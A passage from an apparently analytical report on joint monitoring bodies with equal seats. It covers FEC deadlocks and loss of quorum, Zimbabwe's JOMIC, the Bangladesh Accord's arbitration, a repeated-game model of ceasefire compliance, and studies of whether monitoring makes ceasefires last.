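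Split votes were once rare at the Federal Election Commission. *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing*, by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter enforcement, put them at less than 1% of enforcement votes in 2003. A 2009 study by the Congressional Research Service, a neutral adviser to Congress, found deadlocks in about 13% of enforcement cases. Whenever the commissioners deadlocked, they had voted in party blocs.

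Republican commissioners have published figures that look even worse, because a House committee asked them the broader question of how many cases discussed in closed session had included any vote that fell short of four. *Attachment B*, by Petersen and Hunter, covers 2012 to early 2019, and *Supplemental Responses*, by Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, covers the next four years.

| What they counted | Earlier | Later |
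|---|---|---|
| Enforcement votes that split (Public Citizen) | 0.9% in 2003 | 27.4% in 2017 |
| Substantive votes that deadlocked, in cases closed that year (Ravel) | 2.9% in 2006 | 30% in 2016 |
| Closed cases with at least one deadlocked vote (Ravel) | 4.2% in 2006 | 37.5% in 2016 |
| Cases discussed in closed session with at least one split vote (Petersen and Hunter) | 44.3% in 2012 | 65.3% in 2016 |
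| Cases discussed in closed session with at least one split vote (Cooksey and colleagues) | 85% in April–December 2019 | 50% in January–April 2023 |

The 85% for 2019 is partly due to vacancies. The commission had only four members for most of that year's working months, so one dissent could split a vote. The 50% for early 2023 comes from just 22 cases.

Cooksey and colleagues objected that such counts exaggerate the problem. Commissioners often propose motions they expect to lose, to put a preference on record, and then agree on the outcome. They settle uncontroversial cases by circulating a ballot, so those cases never reach a closed session. Over all four years, 64% of the discussed cases had at least one split vote, or 46.7% if the 168 cases settled by ballot are included. Only 14% of the discussed cases split on every substantive vote, or 10.3% with the ballot cases.

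Weintraub (2019), a Democrat, gives almost the same figure for the preceding years in *Supplementary Responses*, reporting that 16% of discussed cases deadlocked entirely. The two parties therefore roughly agree that about one discussed case in seven has ended in deadlock, but they disagree about whether that is a fault.

Ravel thought the counts understated the damage, because the cases that deadlocked were usually the important ones. The threat of a deadlock also weakened the settlements that did pass, since commissioners who wanted a full penalty had to accept a small one or get nothing. Civil penalties in enforcement cases fell from more than $5.5 million in 2006 to about $595,000 in 2016. Weintraub complained that her colleagues could not find majorities to proceed against the guilty, though they could find them to dismiss complaints against the innocent.

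Lee Goodman, a Republican commissioner whom Ravel quotes, replied that "Congress set this place up to gridlock." An agency that can investigate candidates is dangerous in the hands of one party, and an investigation can damage a campaign even if the candidate is cleared. At a 2023 hearing, another Republican, Trey Trainor, cited an inquiry into a pro-Trump Facebook page, which the commission later dropped, as evidence that the commission had already become a weapon. Roll Call's *Democrats rap FEC gridlock that Republicans say is a feature* (2023) also reports that Sean Cooksey claimed at the hearing that commissioners had reached some bipartisan agreement in 90% of 500 recent cases. This is consistent with the 10.3% that deadlocked throughout, but the 90% includes agreements to dismiss a case as well as agreements to impose a fine.

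The safeguard argument is strongest when commissioners honestly disagree about what the law requires. It is weaker at the first vote, which decides only whether to investigate. The history also suggests that the design does not make gridlock inevitable. The seats and the four-vote rule were the same in 2003, when almost no votes split. The rule gave each party a veto from the start, but deadlock became common only once commissioners began to use it regularly.

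A deadlock at the Federal Election Commission (FEC) does not always protect the accused. A complainant can sue the FEC for failing to act, and the commission needs four votes to defend itself. By 2021 Democratic commissioners were sometimes withholding those votes, so nobody appeared in court for the commission. The judge could then rule for the complainant by default, and the complainant could go on to sue the accused directly. Three commissioners had thus used the lack of a defense in court to get around the deadlock at the commission.

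The commission has been unable to vote at all since 2025. Cooksey resigned that January to work for the vice-president, and Trump removed Weintraub a few weeks later, a move she called illegal. Allen Dickerson's resignation at the end of April left three members, one short of the quorum of four. Trainor left in October, and since then the only two commissioners have been Democrats, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the* (2026).

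Without a quorum, the FEC's staff still publish campaign accounts and accept complaints, but nobody can open an investigation or impose a fine. In the year before it lost its quorum, the FEC closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. It has resolved none since, and its backlog rose from 154 cases to 307 in a year. It also cannot give binding advice. When Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, asked whether campaign money could pay for childcare while she voted, an official told her the answer would have to wait for a quorum. When the Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic fundraising group, sued over the delay in handling its complaint, the court received the FEC's *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026).

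By early December 2026 the commission had gone 19 months without a meeting, its longest period without a quorum in half a century, according to Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). Such a delay can rule out penalties altogether, because the government has five years to seek them in court. UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*, relaying American press coverage, reports that 95 cases are approaching that limit.

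Trump nominated two Republicans to the FEC in February 2026. In *Letter to President Trump re FEC Nominations* (Office of Senator Padilla, 2026), Senate Democrats objected that Trump had ignored their leader's candidate. By October the Senate had not held a hearing on either nominee. The commission's chair wrote in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (Broussard, 2026) that six members would be best but four would be enough. With four members, however, every decision would have to be unanimous.

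### JOMIC, which could not compel anyone

Zimbabwe's Joint Monitoring and Implementation Committee (JOMIC) had no formal vote on which its members could deadlock. It resulted from the 2008 presidential election, in which President Robert Mugabe's party, ZANU-PF, and its supporters used so much violence that the opposition candidate, Morgan Tsvangirai, withdrew from the second round. Under regional pressure, ZANU-PF and the two factions of Tsvangirai's party, the Movement for Democratic Change (MDC), agreed to govern together.

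The *Global Political Agreement* (2008) required the parties to bring every complaint about compliance to JOMIC, which had four senior members from ZANU-PF and four from each MDC faction. The agreement set no voting rule and no penalty. The Southern African Development Community (SADC), the African Union and the regional mediator guaranteed the agreement, so a party that could not resolve a complaint in JOMIC could appeal only to them.

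Zimbabwe's Joint Monitoring and Implementation Committee (JOMIC) began work on 30 January 2009 with three co-chairs, one for each party, who took turns running the meetings. The South African Department of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Affairs on Zimbabwe Joint Monitoring and Implementation Committee (JOMIC) launch* (2009) lists Emmerson Mnangagwa, later president of Zimbabwe, among the initial members.

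JOMIC gave each of its three parties four seats, so the two MDC factions held eight of the twelve and could have outvoted ZANU-PF if they voted together. In practice JOMIC worked by consensus, which protected ZANU-PF from being outvoted. ZANU-PF also had the advantage outside the committee, because Mugabe kept control of the army and much of the police.

JOMIC dealt with complaints about violence, farm seizures and abusive political language. It sent members of rival parties to investigate reports together, and it later set up provincial and district committees in which local officials from all three parties did the same. In November 2011, days after a violent attack on an MDC rally near Harare, the leaders of the three parties jointly met their senior officials and told them to stop the violence.

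Critics called JOMIC toothless because it could establish that party youths had beaten somebody, but the police decided whether to arrest them, and senior commanders openly supported ZANU-PF. JOMIC's members answered that the agreement had never given them powers of arrest. They argued that their job was to get rivals talking, and that local officials who had investigated a fight together were less likely to start the next one. That argument is plausible for a quarrel between villagers, but much less so for violence that a party's leadership wanted.

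At the end of March 2011, SADC leaders meeting in Livingstone, Zambia, criticised the renewed violence and arrests and decided to strengthen JOMIC by sending officials to work alongside it. ZANU-PF objected to foreigners supervising a Zimbabwean body, and the plan moved slowly. The officials would have served as outside witnesses at JOMIC's meetings, but like JOMIC, they had no authority over the police.

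The July 2013 election, which ended the power-sharing government and JOMIC's work, was far less violent than the 2008 election. JOMIC may have helped, but ZANU-PF also had less need for violence because it was better organised than in 2008 and the MDC was weaker. ZANU-PF's leaders also knew that another bloody campaign would lose them the region's recognition.

### The Bangladesh Accord, which sent deadlocks to arbitration

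Clothing companies and trade unions chose almost the opposite arrangement in Bangladesh. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Three weeks later, international brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract to make the brands' supplier factories safe. More than 200 brands eventually joined.

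Brands and unions had equal seats on the steering committee, up to three each, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, supplied a neutral chair. An independent chief inspector decided whether a staircase was safe, without a committee vote. The inspector could not also work for a brand, union or factory, and the committee could not interfere with the inspections unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.

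Engineers inspected each factory and drew up a list of repairs with deadlines. The Accord had to publish the engineers' report within six weeks, so neither brands nor unions could suppress it. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, through loans, better prices or other means. If a factory owner still refused to make them, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from that factory.

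In the first round of inspections, at about 1,100 factories, inspectors found more than 80,000 hazards. The programme grew to more than 1,600 factories with about two million workers. By the end of the five years, in May 2018, the Accord reported that factories had corrected about 85% of the hazards from the initial inspections, a share that later passed 90%.

Most of the repairs under the Accord were probably due to independent inspections, published results and the threat that factories would lose their customers, rather than to the equal seats. A rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, used the same three methods, but unions did not help to govern it. North American companies including Walmart and Gap set it up after refusing to sign the Accord. It covered fewer factories and reported correcting 93% of their hazards by the end of 2018. The unions' seats and the Accord's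 arbitration clause mattered most when a brand itself failed to do its part.

Under the Accord, a union could take its complaint to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority. Either side could then go to binding arbitration, and national courts could enforce the award, much as they enforce awards between companies.

In 2016 the two global union federations in the Accord, IndustriALL and UNI, used the clause against two brands, whose names remained confidential. They accused the brands of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time and failing to ensure that the suppliers could pay for them. The steering committee had not resolved either dispute, and the brands argued that the arbitrators could not hear the cases because there was no committee decision to appeal. The arbitrators rejected this objection in September 2017. If they had accepted it, any deadlock in the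 committee would have protected the accused brand.

Both brands then settled before a ruling on the merits, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. The terms of the December settlement are mostly secret. In the January settlement, the brand paid $2.3 million, of which $2 million went to repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest to a union fund for workers in supply chains. The threat of a binding award secured money that the committee could not. But each case took more than a year, a long delay for people working in buildings without fire doors.

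In most joint monitoring bodies the members judge one another. The Accord's inspectors mostly judged factory owners, who had no seats, so an unfavourable report did not directly convict either side of the committee. That made independent inspection much easier for the members to accept, and it gave the owners a grievance. One of them sued, and a Bangladeshi court ordered the Accord to close its local operation. After long negotiations, a new body called the RMG Sustainability Council took over the inspections in June 2020, with equal numbers of directors from the factory owners, the brands and the unions. (RMG stands for ready-made garments.)

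The labour groups that had promoted the Accord were worried because owners would now help supervise the inspection of their own buildings. In 2021 brands and unions signed a successor contract, the International Accord, which supports the council's work and keeps binding arbitration between them, so brands still face enforceable claims if they neglect their duties.

### Matching the rule to the question

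Members should not vote on what inspectors saw. If the inspectors measure a crack in a wall or find a gun behind a gate, a vote adds no information and gives the guilty side a chance to suppress the finding. It is better to choose an inspector jointly and then keep the committee out of the inspections, as the Accord does, and to set a fixed date for publication. Where the rivals insist on their own inspectors, they can at least agree to publish conflicting reports side by side if nobody can reconcile them.

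Investigations should go ahead by default: one side should be able to open a case alone, and stopping it should take votes from both. The main argument for this is the record of the FEC, whose members could block an inquiry before anyone knew the facts. A party could overwhelm its rival with complaints, but a yearly quota of inspections for each side and a firm deadline for each case would limit that.

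A formal finding of violation needs more protection for the accused. Requiring votes from both sides helps prevent wrongful findings, but in a polarised body it also lets a guilty side block the finding. A neutral chair with a casting vote is better if both parties will accept being overruled. If they won't, the body should publish the tied vote with each side's reasons, so that mediators and donors can judge for themselves.

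Arbitration suits disputes about what the agreement means or who owes whom money, because they usually depend on documents and the losing side can comply by paying or by changing its conduct later. The FEC has no comparable way to settle its own disagreements about the law, and in that 2009 study its members deadlocked on about 17% of requests for legal advice. Arbitration is too slow for urgent questions, such as those about a column of tanks, which need an inspector on the spot or a chair who can decide that day.

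Consensus is a sensible rule for amending the agreement or extending it to a new district, because both sides must cooperate to carry out these decisions, and the old terms still apply if the talks fail. It is a poor rule for complaints, because a deadlock means the body makes no finding, which usually suits the party that broke the agreement.

A ceasefire body may find these rules hard to copy, even if the parties like them. The unions could threaten the brands with arbitration because brands own property in countries with working courts. A rebel commander may own nothing that a court could seize, and a government can ignore an award against its army. In Zimbabwe, a casting vote or an arbitrator might have produced a clear finding on who attacked a rally, but the same police would still have decided whether to make an arrest.

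## When does monitoring make compliance the better choice?

The prospect of being found in violation can deter a party from cheating even if no police will act on the finding, because the other party may respond by breaking its own promises. Whether that threat is enough depends on how much the party could gain by cheating, how much it would lose if the agreement ended, and how likely the monitoring body is to detect the cheating. Game theorists study this problem as a repeated game, in which the same parties face the same choice many times.

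### The basic condition

Suppose armies A and B have a ceasefire and each decides every month whether to comply. If both comply, each gets *c* points that month because roads stay open and soldiers stay alive. An army that cheats, perhaps by moving a heavy gun back into a town, gets an extra *g* points that month. The detection probability *q* is the chance that the joint body finds and confirms the violation. A confirmed violation ends the ceasefire for good, and both armies get 0 points from then on.

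Armies also care less about next month than about this one. Let *d* be the weight an army gives next month relative to this month. If *d* is 0.9, a point next month is worth 0.9 points now, and a point the month after is worth 0.81. If an army expects both sides to keep complying, its expected total is *c* + *dc* + *d*²*c* + …, which equals *c*/(1 − *d*).

If A cheats this month, it gains *g* at once. With probability *q* it also loses everything the ceasefire would have brought from next month onwards, which is worth *dc*/(1 − *d*) today. Complying is at least as good as cheating when the expected loss covers the gain:

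*q* × *dc*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *g*, which rearranges to *q* ≥ *g*(1 − *d*)/(*dc*).

With *c* = 1, *g* = 2 and *d* = 0.9, the ceasefire is worth 10 points in total to A, which would lose 9 of them if the ceasefire ended at the start of next month. Cheating gains A 2 points, so A complies if *q* is at least 2/9, or about 0.22. The body can miss three violations out of four and still deter cheating, because the possible loss is more than four times the gain.

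Making peace more valuable can also satisfy the condition. If each quiet month were worth 2 points instead of 1, the body would need to catch only 11% of violations, so aid that flows only while the ceasefire holds can deter as well as extra inspectors can. Impatience makes deterrence harder. A general who expects to lose his post soon might have a *d* of 0.8, and the body would then need to catch 50% of his violations to deter him.

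### Blocked findings, false alarms and expected walkouts

Suppose inspectors detect 40% of violations, above the required 22%. If a consensus rule lets the accused army block half of the resulting findings, the effective detection probability falls to 0.20. The expected loss from cheating is then 0.20 × 9 = 1.8 points, which is less than the gain of 2, so A cheats even though the inspectors detect as many violations as before.

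False alarms do damage in a different way. Let *f* be the chance that the body finds a violation in a month when both armies complied, perhaps because a local militia fired the shell. Each month the ceasefire now survives with probability 1 − *f*, so its total value falls to *c*/(1 − *d*(1 − *f*)). An honest army also runs the risk *f*, which means that only the extra risk from cheating, *q* − *f*, can deter. The condition becomes:

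*q* ≥ *f* + *g*(1 − *d*(1 − *f*))/(*dc*).

If *f* is 0.05, or one mistake every twenty months on average, the body must catch about 37% of violations instead of 22%. At that rate, even an honest ceasefire would last only 20 months on average, and armies that expect this have less to lose by cheating.

Now suppose there are no false alarms, but A believes there is a 20% chance each month that B will walk out for reasons of its own. A point next month counts only if B is still there, so *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the required detection probability rises to about 0.78.

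| Situation | Total value of the ceasefire, in points | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 10 | 0.22 |
| Accused army blocks half the findings | 10 | 0.44 before blocking |
| False alarm in 5% of months | 6.9 | 0.37 |
| 20% chance each month that the rival leaves | 3.6 | 0.78 |
| False alarms and possible departure together | 3.2 | 0.93 |

*All rows use c = 1, g = 2 and an original d of 0.9.*

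Expecting B to withdraw can therefore lead A to cheat while B is still taking part. B's officers may still attend every meeting and inspect as carefully as ever, but A doubts that the ceasefire will last, so it has less to lose by cheating. Once the monthly chance of a walkout passes about 26%, A would cheat even if the body caught every violation. If B expects A to cheat, it has more reason to leave.

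### Telling accidents from violations

A cartel has a similar problem. Its members agree to produce less so that the price stays high, but each can see only the market price. A low price may mean that a member cheated or that customers bought less. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows how a cartel could police itself under this uncertainty. The firms hold back production as long as the price stays above a trigger level. When the price falls below that level, they all compete normally for a fixed time and then hold back production again.

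In this model nobody cheats, yet price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms can work out that weak demand was the cause, but they have to go through with the price war anyway, because otherwise any firm could overproduce next time and blame weak demand.

When a shell lands and the two armies have no joint body, neither headquarters knows who fired it, and letting it pass would invite more. A joint body can send a team to find out, as the mixed patrols in the Nuba Mountains did. Even if this catches no additional cheats, it helps by clearing the innocent. If investigation cuts false alarms from 5% of months to 1%, the detection probability needed to make compliance the better choice falls from 0.37 to about 0.25.

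The body also gives both armies the same information at the same time. Without it, each acts on its own reports. If each army wrongly concludes in 5% of months that the other has cheated, and their mistakes are independent, almost 10% of months when neither cheats end in retaliation, and the detection requirement rises to about 0.51. The army that suffers the retaliation sees an unprovoked attack and has good reason to respond. A joint finding can help even if it doesn't persuade everyone, because each side knows what the other has been told.

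Shared information can still be wrong. Clarke (1983), discussing the economist George Stigler's earlier work on cartels, noted that even when firms pool what they know, apparent cheating may just be unusual data. Likewise, two armies that inspect the same crater may both be unsure who made it.

In the example, letting the accused army block findings leaves monitoring too weak to make compliance the better choice, even though blocking stops false alarms as well as true findings. Without blocking, inspectors who catch 40% of violations and raise false alarms in 5% of months just meet the requirement of 37%. If the army blocks half of both kinds of finding, false alarms fall to 2.5% of months and the requirement drops to about 30%, but the body confirms only 20% of violations. Blocking helps only if it stops mostly mistaken findings, and an army accused of something it really did has at least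 as much reason to object.

In Green and Porter's model, firms resume cooperating after a price war, and a ceasefire could likewise suspend cooperation after a violation is found instead of ending it permanently. With false alarms in 5% of months, suspending cooperation for eight months after each finding raises the total value of the ceasefire from 6.9 points to about 8. But it also weakens the penalty for cheating, so the body has to catch about 54% of violations to deter it, instead of 37%. Suspensions suit a body with good inspectors, while a body that catches few violations needs a harsher threat and must accept that a false alarm may end the agreement.

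### What the model leaves out

The numbers illustrate how the condition works and are not estimates for any real ceasefire. Nobody knows *c* and *g* in South Kivu, and the parties have to guess their chances of getting caught. Meeting the condition makes compliance possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each army expects the other to cheat whatever happens, neither gains by keeping its promises.

An army may not act as a single decision-maker. A local commander who steals relief supplies keeps the whole gain, while everyone suffers if the ceasefire collapses. His superiors may want to comply and still be unable to stop him. A party that has decided to cheat can also choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to see, so an average detection rate may make the monitoring body look more effective than it is.

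A more serious problem is that the victim may not want to carry out the threat. If B ends the ceasefire over one gun, it also loses its own 10 points. A can guess that B will put up with small violations, and may try a series of them.

The United States faced this choice over a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty strictly limited defences against nuclear missiles and required early-warning radars to be on the edge of each country's territory, facing outwards. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, recount that the Krasnoyarsk radar was 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. The Soviet Union said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate it. The treaty stayed in force throughout, and the United States never seriously considered leaving over the radar.

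In the model, a confirmed violation ends all cooperation, but here the treaty survived a violation that both sides eventually acknowledged. American leaders tolerated it because one radar did not threaten the basic bargain that neither side would build a national missile defence. They did, however, link the dispute to progress on future arms agreements. They could more easily carry out a threat to withhold the next agreement than a threat to give up the existing one.

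### When the balance of power shifts

The model also assumes that both armies get 0 if the ceasefire collapses, but an army that has grown stronger may expect to do quite well from renewed fighting. If it would get *u* points a month, it loses only *c* − *u* a month after a finding, and the required detection probability becomes *g*(1 − *d*)/(*d*(*c* − *u*)). With *u* at 0.5, the body must catch 44% of violations. With *u* at 0.8, the formula gives 1.11. A probability can't exceed 1, so even certain detection would not deter the army.

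The side that is getting weaker may be more dangerous, because it has a reason to attack while it can still win. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that under very broad conditions there are settlements both sides would prefer to a costly and risky war. Sometimes they fail to reach one because each hides its strength or bluffs about its resolve, and better information can help with that. At other times they can see the right settlement but cannot trust each other to keep it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power can cause this second kind of failure even when both sides know everything about each other.

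Suppose A and B dispute a territory that yields 1 point a month, or 10 points in total with *d* at 0.9. War would destroy a fifth of that value, leaving 8 points. A has an 80% chance of winning, so war is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 points to A and 1.6 to B. Peace preserves all 10 points, so a split of 7 for A and 3 for B would leave both better off than fighting.

Next month, however, B will receive new weapons, and A's chance of winning will fall to 30% and stay there. War will then be worth only 2.4 points to A, and B will have no reason to leave A with more than that. The most A can get from peace is the territory's whole yield this month plus 2.4 points from next month on, or 1 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 3.16. This is less than half of what A can expect from attacking now. B would gladly promise A its 7 points, but both know that B will be strong enough to break the promise.

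Inspections can't fix this, because A is not worried about hidden violations. Even if a joint body accurately reported every week that both sides had kept every term, A would still attack before the weapons arrived.

Slowing the shift in power can help. If A's chance of winning fell by 5 percentage points a month for ten months, B could prevent an attack each month by handing over that month's yield. Monitoring helps with this when the agreement itself causes the shift, as when rebels hand in their weapons. Inspectors can confirm each small step before the next one begins, so neither side has to give up most of its strength in return for only a promise.

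Information can even make a war start sooner. Powell points out that British leaders grew more certain during the 1930s about what Hitler wanted, and that this made them less willing to concede. He also cites Fearon, who observes that after a few years of civil war, fighters usually know each other's strength and resolve well. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the later years of such wars, and a body that only supplies facts may be of little use to the people fighting them.

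It is less clear how often power shifts fast enough to matter. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) describes large, rapid economic shifts as exceedingly rare. Ceasefires are more exposed to military shifts, since a shipment of drones or the departure of an ally's troops can change the local balance of power within weeks.

### Do violators need help or punishment?

In the model, every violation is a choice, but Chayes and Chayes, two American lawyers, argued that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. Officials don't have time to reweigh the pros and cons of every rule, so they usually follow the rule. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, and most feel some obligation to keep their word.

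"On Compliance" traces most apparent treaty breaches to unclear wording, a lack of capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy or a society. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory. Before building the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviet Union had put others as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still on the edge of so large a country. The United States didn't object, and some observers thought this had encouraged the Soviets to go further.

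Incapacity is easier to see in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Four years later, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it controls. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to collect the figures, so punishing them would not have produced any data.

Chayes and Chayes also thought that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance. American police mostly ignore drivers who go slightly over the speed limit, and the roads still work. On this view a monitoring body should clarify the rules, arrange technical help and make everyone's conduct visible, and it should rarely need to threaten anyone.

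Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that good compliance may only mean that governments make promises that are easy to keep. They compared treaties to school orchestras that lose most of their rehearsals but still make few mistakes because they switch to simpler music. Someone who only counted mistakes would wrongly conclude that rehearsals are useless.

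They called an agreement deep if it makes governments behave very differently than they would have without it. A deeper agreement is worth more to everyone, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. In the ceasefire example, if a deeper agreement doubled *c* to 2 and quadrupled *g* to 8, the detection probability needed would double to 0.44.

Downs and colleagues illustrated this with two countries that each charge 100% tariffs and consider cutting them together. The threat of a two-period trade war is enough to protect a 5% cut. Deeper cuts require the threat of a longer war, and even the threat of a permanent one cannot support a cut of more than 37.19%. These figures depend on their assumptions, but the pattern follows whenever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating.

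Their best evidence is that many successful arms agreements required little. The first US–Soviet agreement on offensive nuclear missiles, in 1972, froze land-based launchers at about the number each side already had or was building. The second, in 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The Montreal Protocol, which the other school often cites, came into force after most of the early cuts in emissions had happened.

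Later arms treaties are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 cut warheads by about 40% without provisions for punishment. They answered that the Soviet political system was changing so much that the treaty may have required less of a departure from what the parties would have done anyway than it seemed to. That is plausible, but their claim becomes very difficult to test if every deep treaty without punishment can be reclassified as shallow afterward.

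The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Chayes and Chayes called the general tendency to comply an assumption that nobody could verify. They also accepted that governments may settle for looser terms when they doubt that others will comply, which is most of the argument about the orchestras. Downs and colleagues conceded that new ideas, technology and political change had done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined.

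Some agreements clearly need the threat of punishment to secure compliance. Between the world wars, the leading naval powers agreed to limit the size of their warships, but Japan and Italy both built cruisers about 20% heavier than they announced. Both navies had the technical ability to comply. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew of or suspected.

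Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governed world trade from 1948, a country that lost a case could veto the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments negotiated much deeper commitments for the World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in 1995, they agreed that a ruling would stand unless every member rejected it. Downs and colleagues doubted that governments would have accepted the deeper commitments without this change. In December 2019, the WTO's appeals body lost the members it needed to hear cases, so a losing country could once again block a ruling by appealing it.

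Oil pollution from tankers offers evidence for both schools. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Inspectors could rarely catch a ship emptying its tanks at night in mid-ocean. New rules negotiated in 1978 required separate tanks for ballast water, which anyone could check in port, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Chayes and Chayes's approach explains the value of a rule that makes conduct visible. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. Because detection and punishment increased together, we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

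Ceasefires usually involve both misunderstandings and deliberate breaches. When Congolese inspectors have no agreed map of the front line, some complaints about an advance are honest disagreements that a map would settle. Capturing a town, however, is a deliberate breach.

A monitoring body often cannot tell at first whether a party is unable to comply or unwilling, and offering help is an easy way to find out. An army that says it has no trucks to move its guns will probably accept trucks if it is telling the truth. If it accepts them and still doesn't move the guns, it needs a new excuse, and the other members have a much stronger case for a penalty. The Bangladesh Accord offered help to pay for repairs first and kept a boycott as a last resort.

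## Do agreements with joint monitoring bodies last longer?

On average, ceasefires with monitoring last longer than ceasefires without it, both in wars between states and in civil wars. Monitors are not assigned at random, so it is much harder to tell how much of the difference monitoring causes. The data also rarely include how many seats each side had, so they provide very little evidence about the effect of equal seats.

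### Why a simple comparison can mislead

Suppose monitoring has no effect on whether a ceasefire lasts. Of 200 ceasefires, 100 are between armies that want peace, and 80% of these last five years. The other 100 are between armies that only want a rest, and 20% of these last five years. If 75 of the pairs that want peace set up a monitoring body but only 25 of the other pairs do, then 65 of the 100 monitored ceasefires last, compared with 35 of the 100 unmonitored ones. Monitoring looks effective only because armies that want peace are more likely to set it up.

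The bias can also run the other way. If outsiders send monitors mainly to the worst wars, so that 75 of the unwilling pairs have them and only 25 of the willing pairs do, the two results swap. Even if monitoring raised every ceasefire's chance of lasting by 15 percentage points, only 50% of monitored ceasefires would last, compared with 65% of unmonitored ones.

Colombia's government and the FARC, then the country's largest rebel army, ran a joint monitoring mission with the United Nations from September 2016, according to *Ceasefire monitoring* (Buchanan, Clayton and Ramsbotham, 2021), a report for the peacebuilding organisation Conciliation Resources. By then the two sides had almost stopped fighting. *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts* (Sticher, 2021) lists only five battle deaths between them from mid-July 2015 to the end of November 2016, three of them before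 the mission began. For most of that time, the FARC was observing a ceasefire that it had declared alone and that nobody monitored.

Ukraine attracted monitors because peace there was hard to keep. After fighting broke out in the east in 2014, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe expanded its mission from 100 monitors to almost 1,500, along a front line of 500 kilometres. Violations still continued daily for years. Anyone who simply compared Ukraine with Colombia would conclude that monitoring caused the shelling in Ukraine as well as the calm in Colombia.

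### Ceasefires between states

The best-known attempt to deal with this problem is *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), by the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna. She studied some four dozen ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to the 1990s, using hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that a peace that has lasted so far will collapse in the next period. The method can include ceasefires that are still holding, even though nobody knows yet how long they will last.

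Fortna found that stronger agreements went with longer peace even after she controlled for conditions that make peace easier or harder to keep, including how decisively one side had won, how destructive the war had been and how strong each side was. She used these controls to address the main objection to her argument, that enemies who are unlikely to fight again sign detailed agreements, and the agreements then get credit for the peace.

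Four measures stood out: joint commissions for settling disputes, peacekeepers, demilitarised zones and third-party guarantees. Joint commissions are the most similar to bodies with equal seats, and evidence that the other three work does not show that joint commissions do. Peacekeepers are outsiders, demilitarised zones keep the armies apart whether or not anyone meets to discuss complaints, and a third-party guarantee is a promise that an outside power will respond if the peace breaks down.

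The effect of joint commissions is hard to separate from the effects of other measures because diplomats often negotiated them as a package. The 1953 Korean armistice created a joint commission and a demilitarised zone four kilometres wide, and the United States kept troops in the South. The 1949 armistice between Egypt and Israel combined its joint commission with a demilitarised area and UN observers. With only a few dozen ceasefires to compare, the estimated effect of one measure can depend heavily on a handful of agreements that had it without the others.

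The commissions Fortna studied also settled disputes, and only some of them inspected anything. Their apparent success could come from giving the parties a place to explain accidental shootings, without making deliberate violations any easier to catch.

In *Peace Time* (2004), Fortna found that states usually invest more in keeping the peace when it is hardest to keep. If so, a simple comparison understates the effect of agreements, as in the example where outsiders sent monitors to the worst wars. This is good evidence against the claim that agreements only reflect conditions that already favored peace.

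Controlling for how long and bloody a war was does not settle whether joint monitoring bodies make agreements last longer, because researchers can control only for what they can measure. Two pairs of states may have fought equally long and bloody wars, while one pair privately wants peace and the other is waiting for new tanks. If the first pair is more willing to accept a joint commission, researchers will still attribute the effect of those states' intentions to the commission.

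### Settlements of civil wars

Scholars usually attribute the return of civil war to the warring sides' inability to trust each other's promises. In *Information, Agreement Design, and the Durability of Civil War Settlements*, Mattes and Savun (2010) instead examined uncertainty about the other side's military strength, which they argued may persist after the fighting ends.

A study of settlements reached between 1945 and 2005 looked for provisions that reduce the rivals' uncertainty about each other, such as international monitoring and a duty to hand over military information that a third party can verify. Settlements with more of these provisions were less likely to collapse, which supports the idea that verified information helps to prevent war. But much of that information passes through outsiders, so the result applies equally to purely international missions. The result may also overstate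 the effect of monitoring, because a rebel commander who plans to fight again has good reason to reject a duty to disclose where his weapons are.

Joshi, Lee and Mac Ginty (2017), in *Built-in Safeguards and the Implementation of Civil War Peace Accords*, measured how much of each accord the parties carried out, using data from 34 comprehensive accords signed since 1989. They found better implementation where accords included safeguards, which they defined as transitional power-sharing, procedures for resolving disputes, and verification. Implementation is a useful measure because a ceasefire can last for years while neither side does anything else it promised. The finding is open to the same objection, since a government that intends to carry out an accord has less to fear from being checked.

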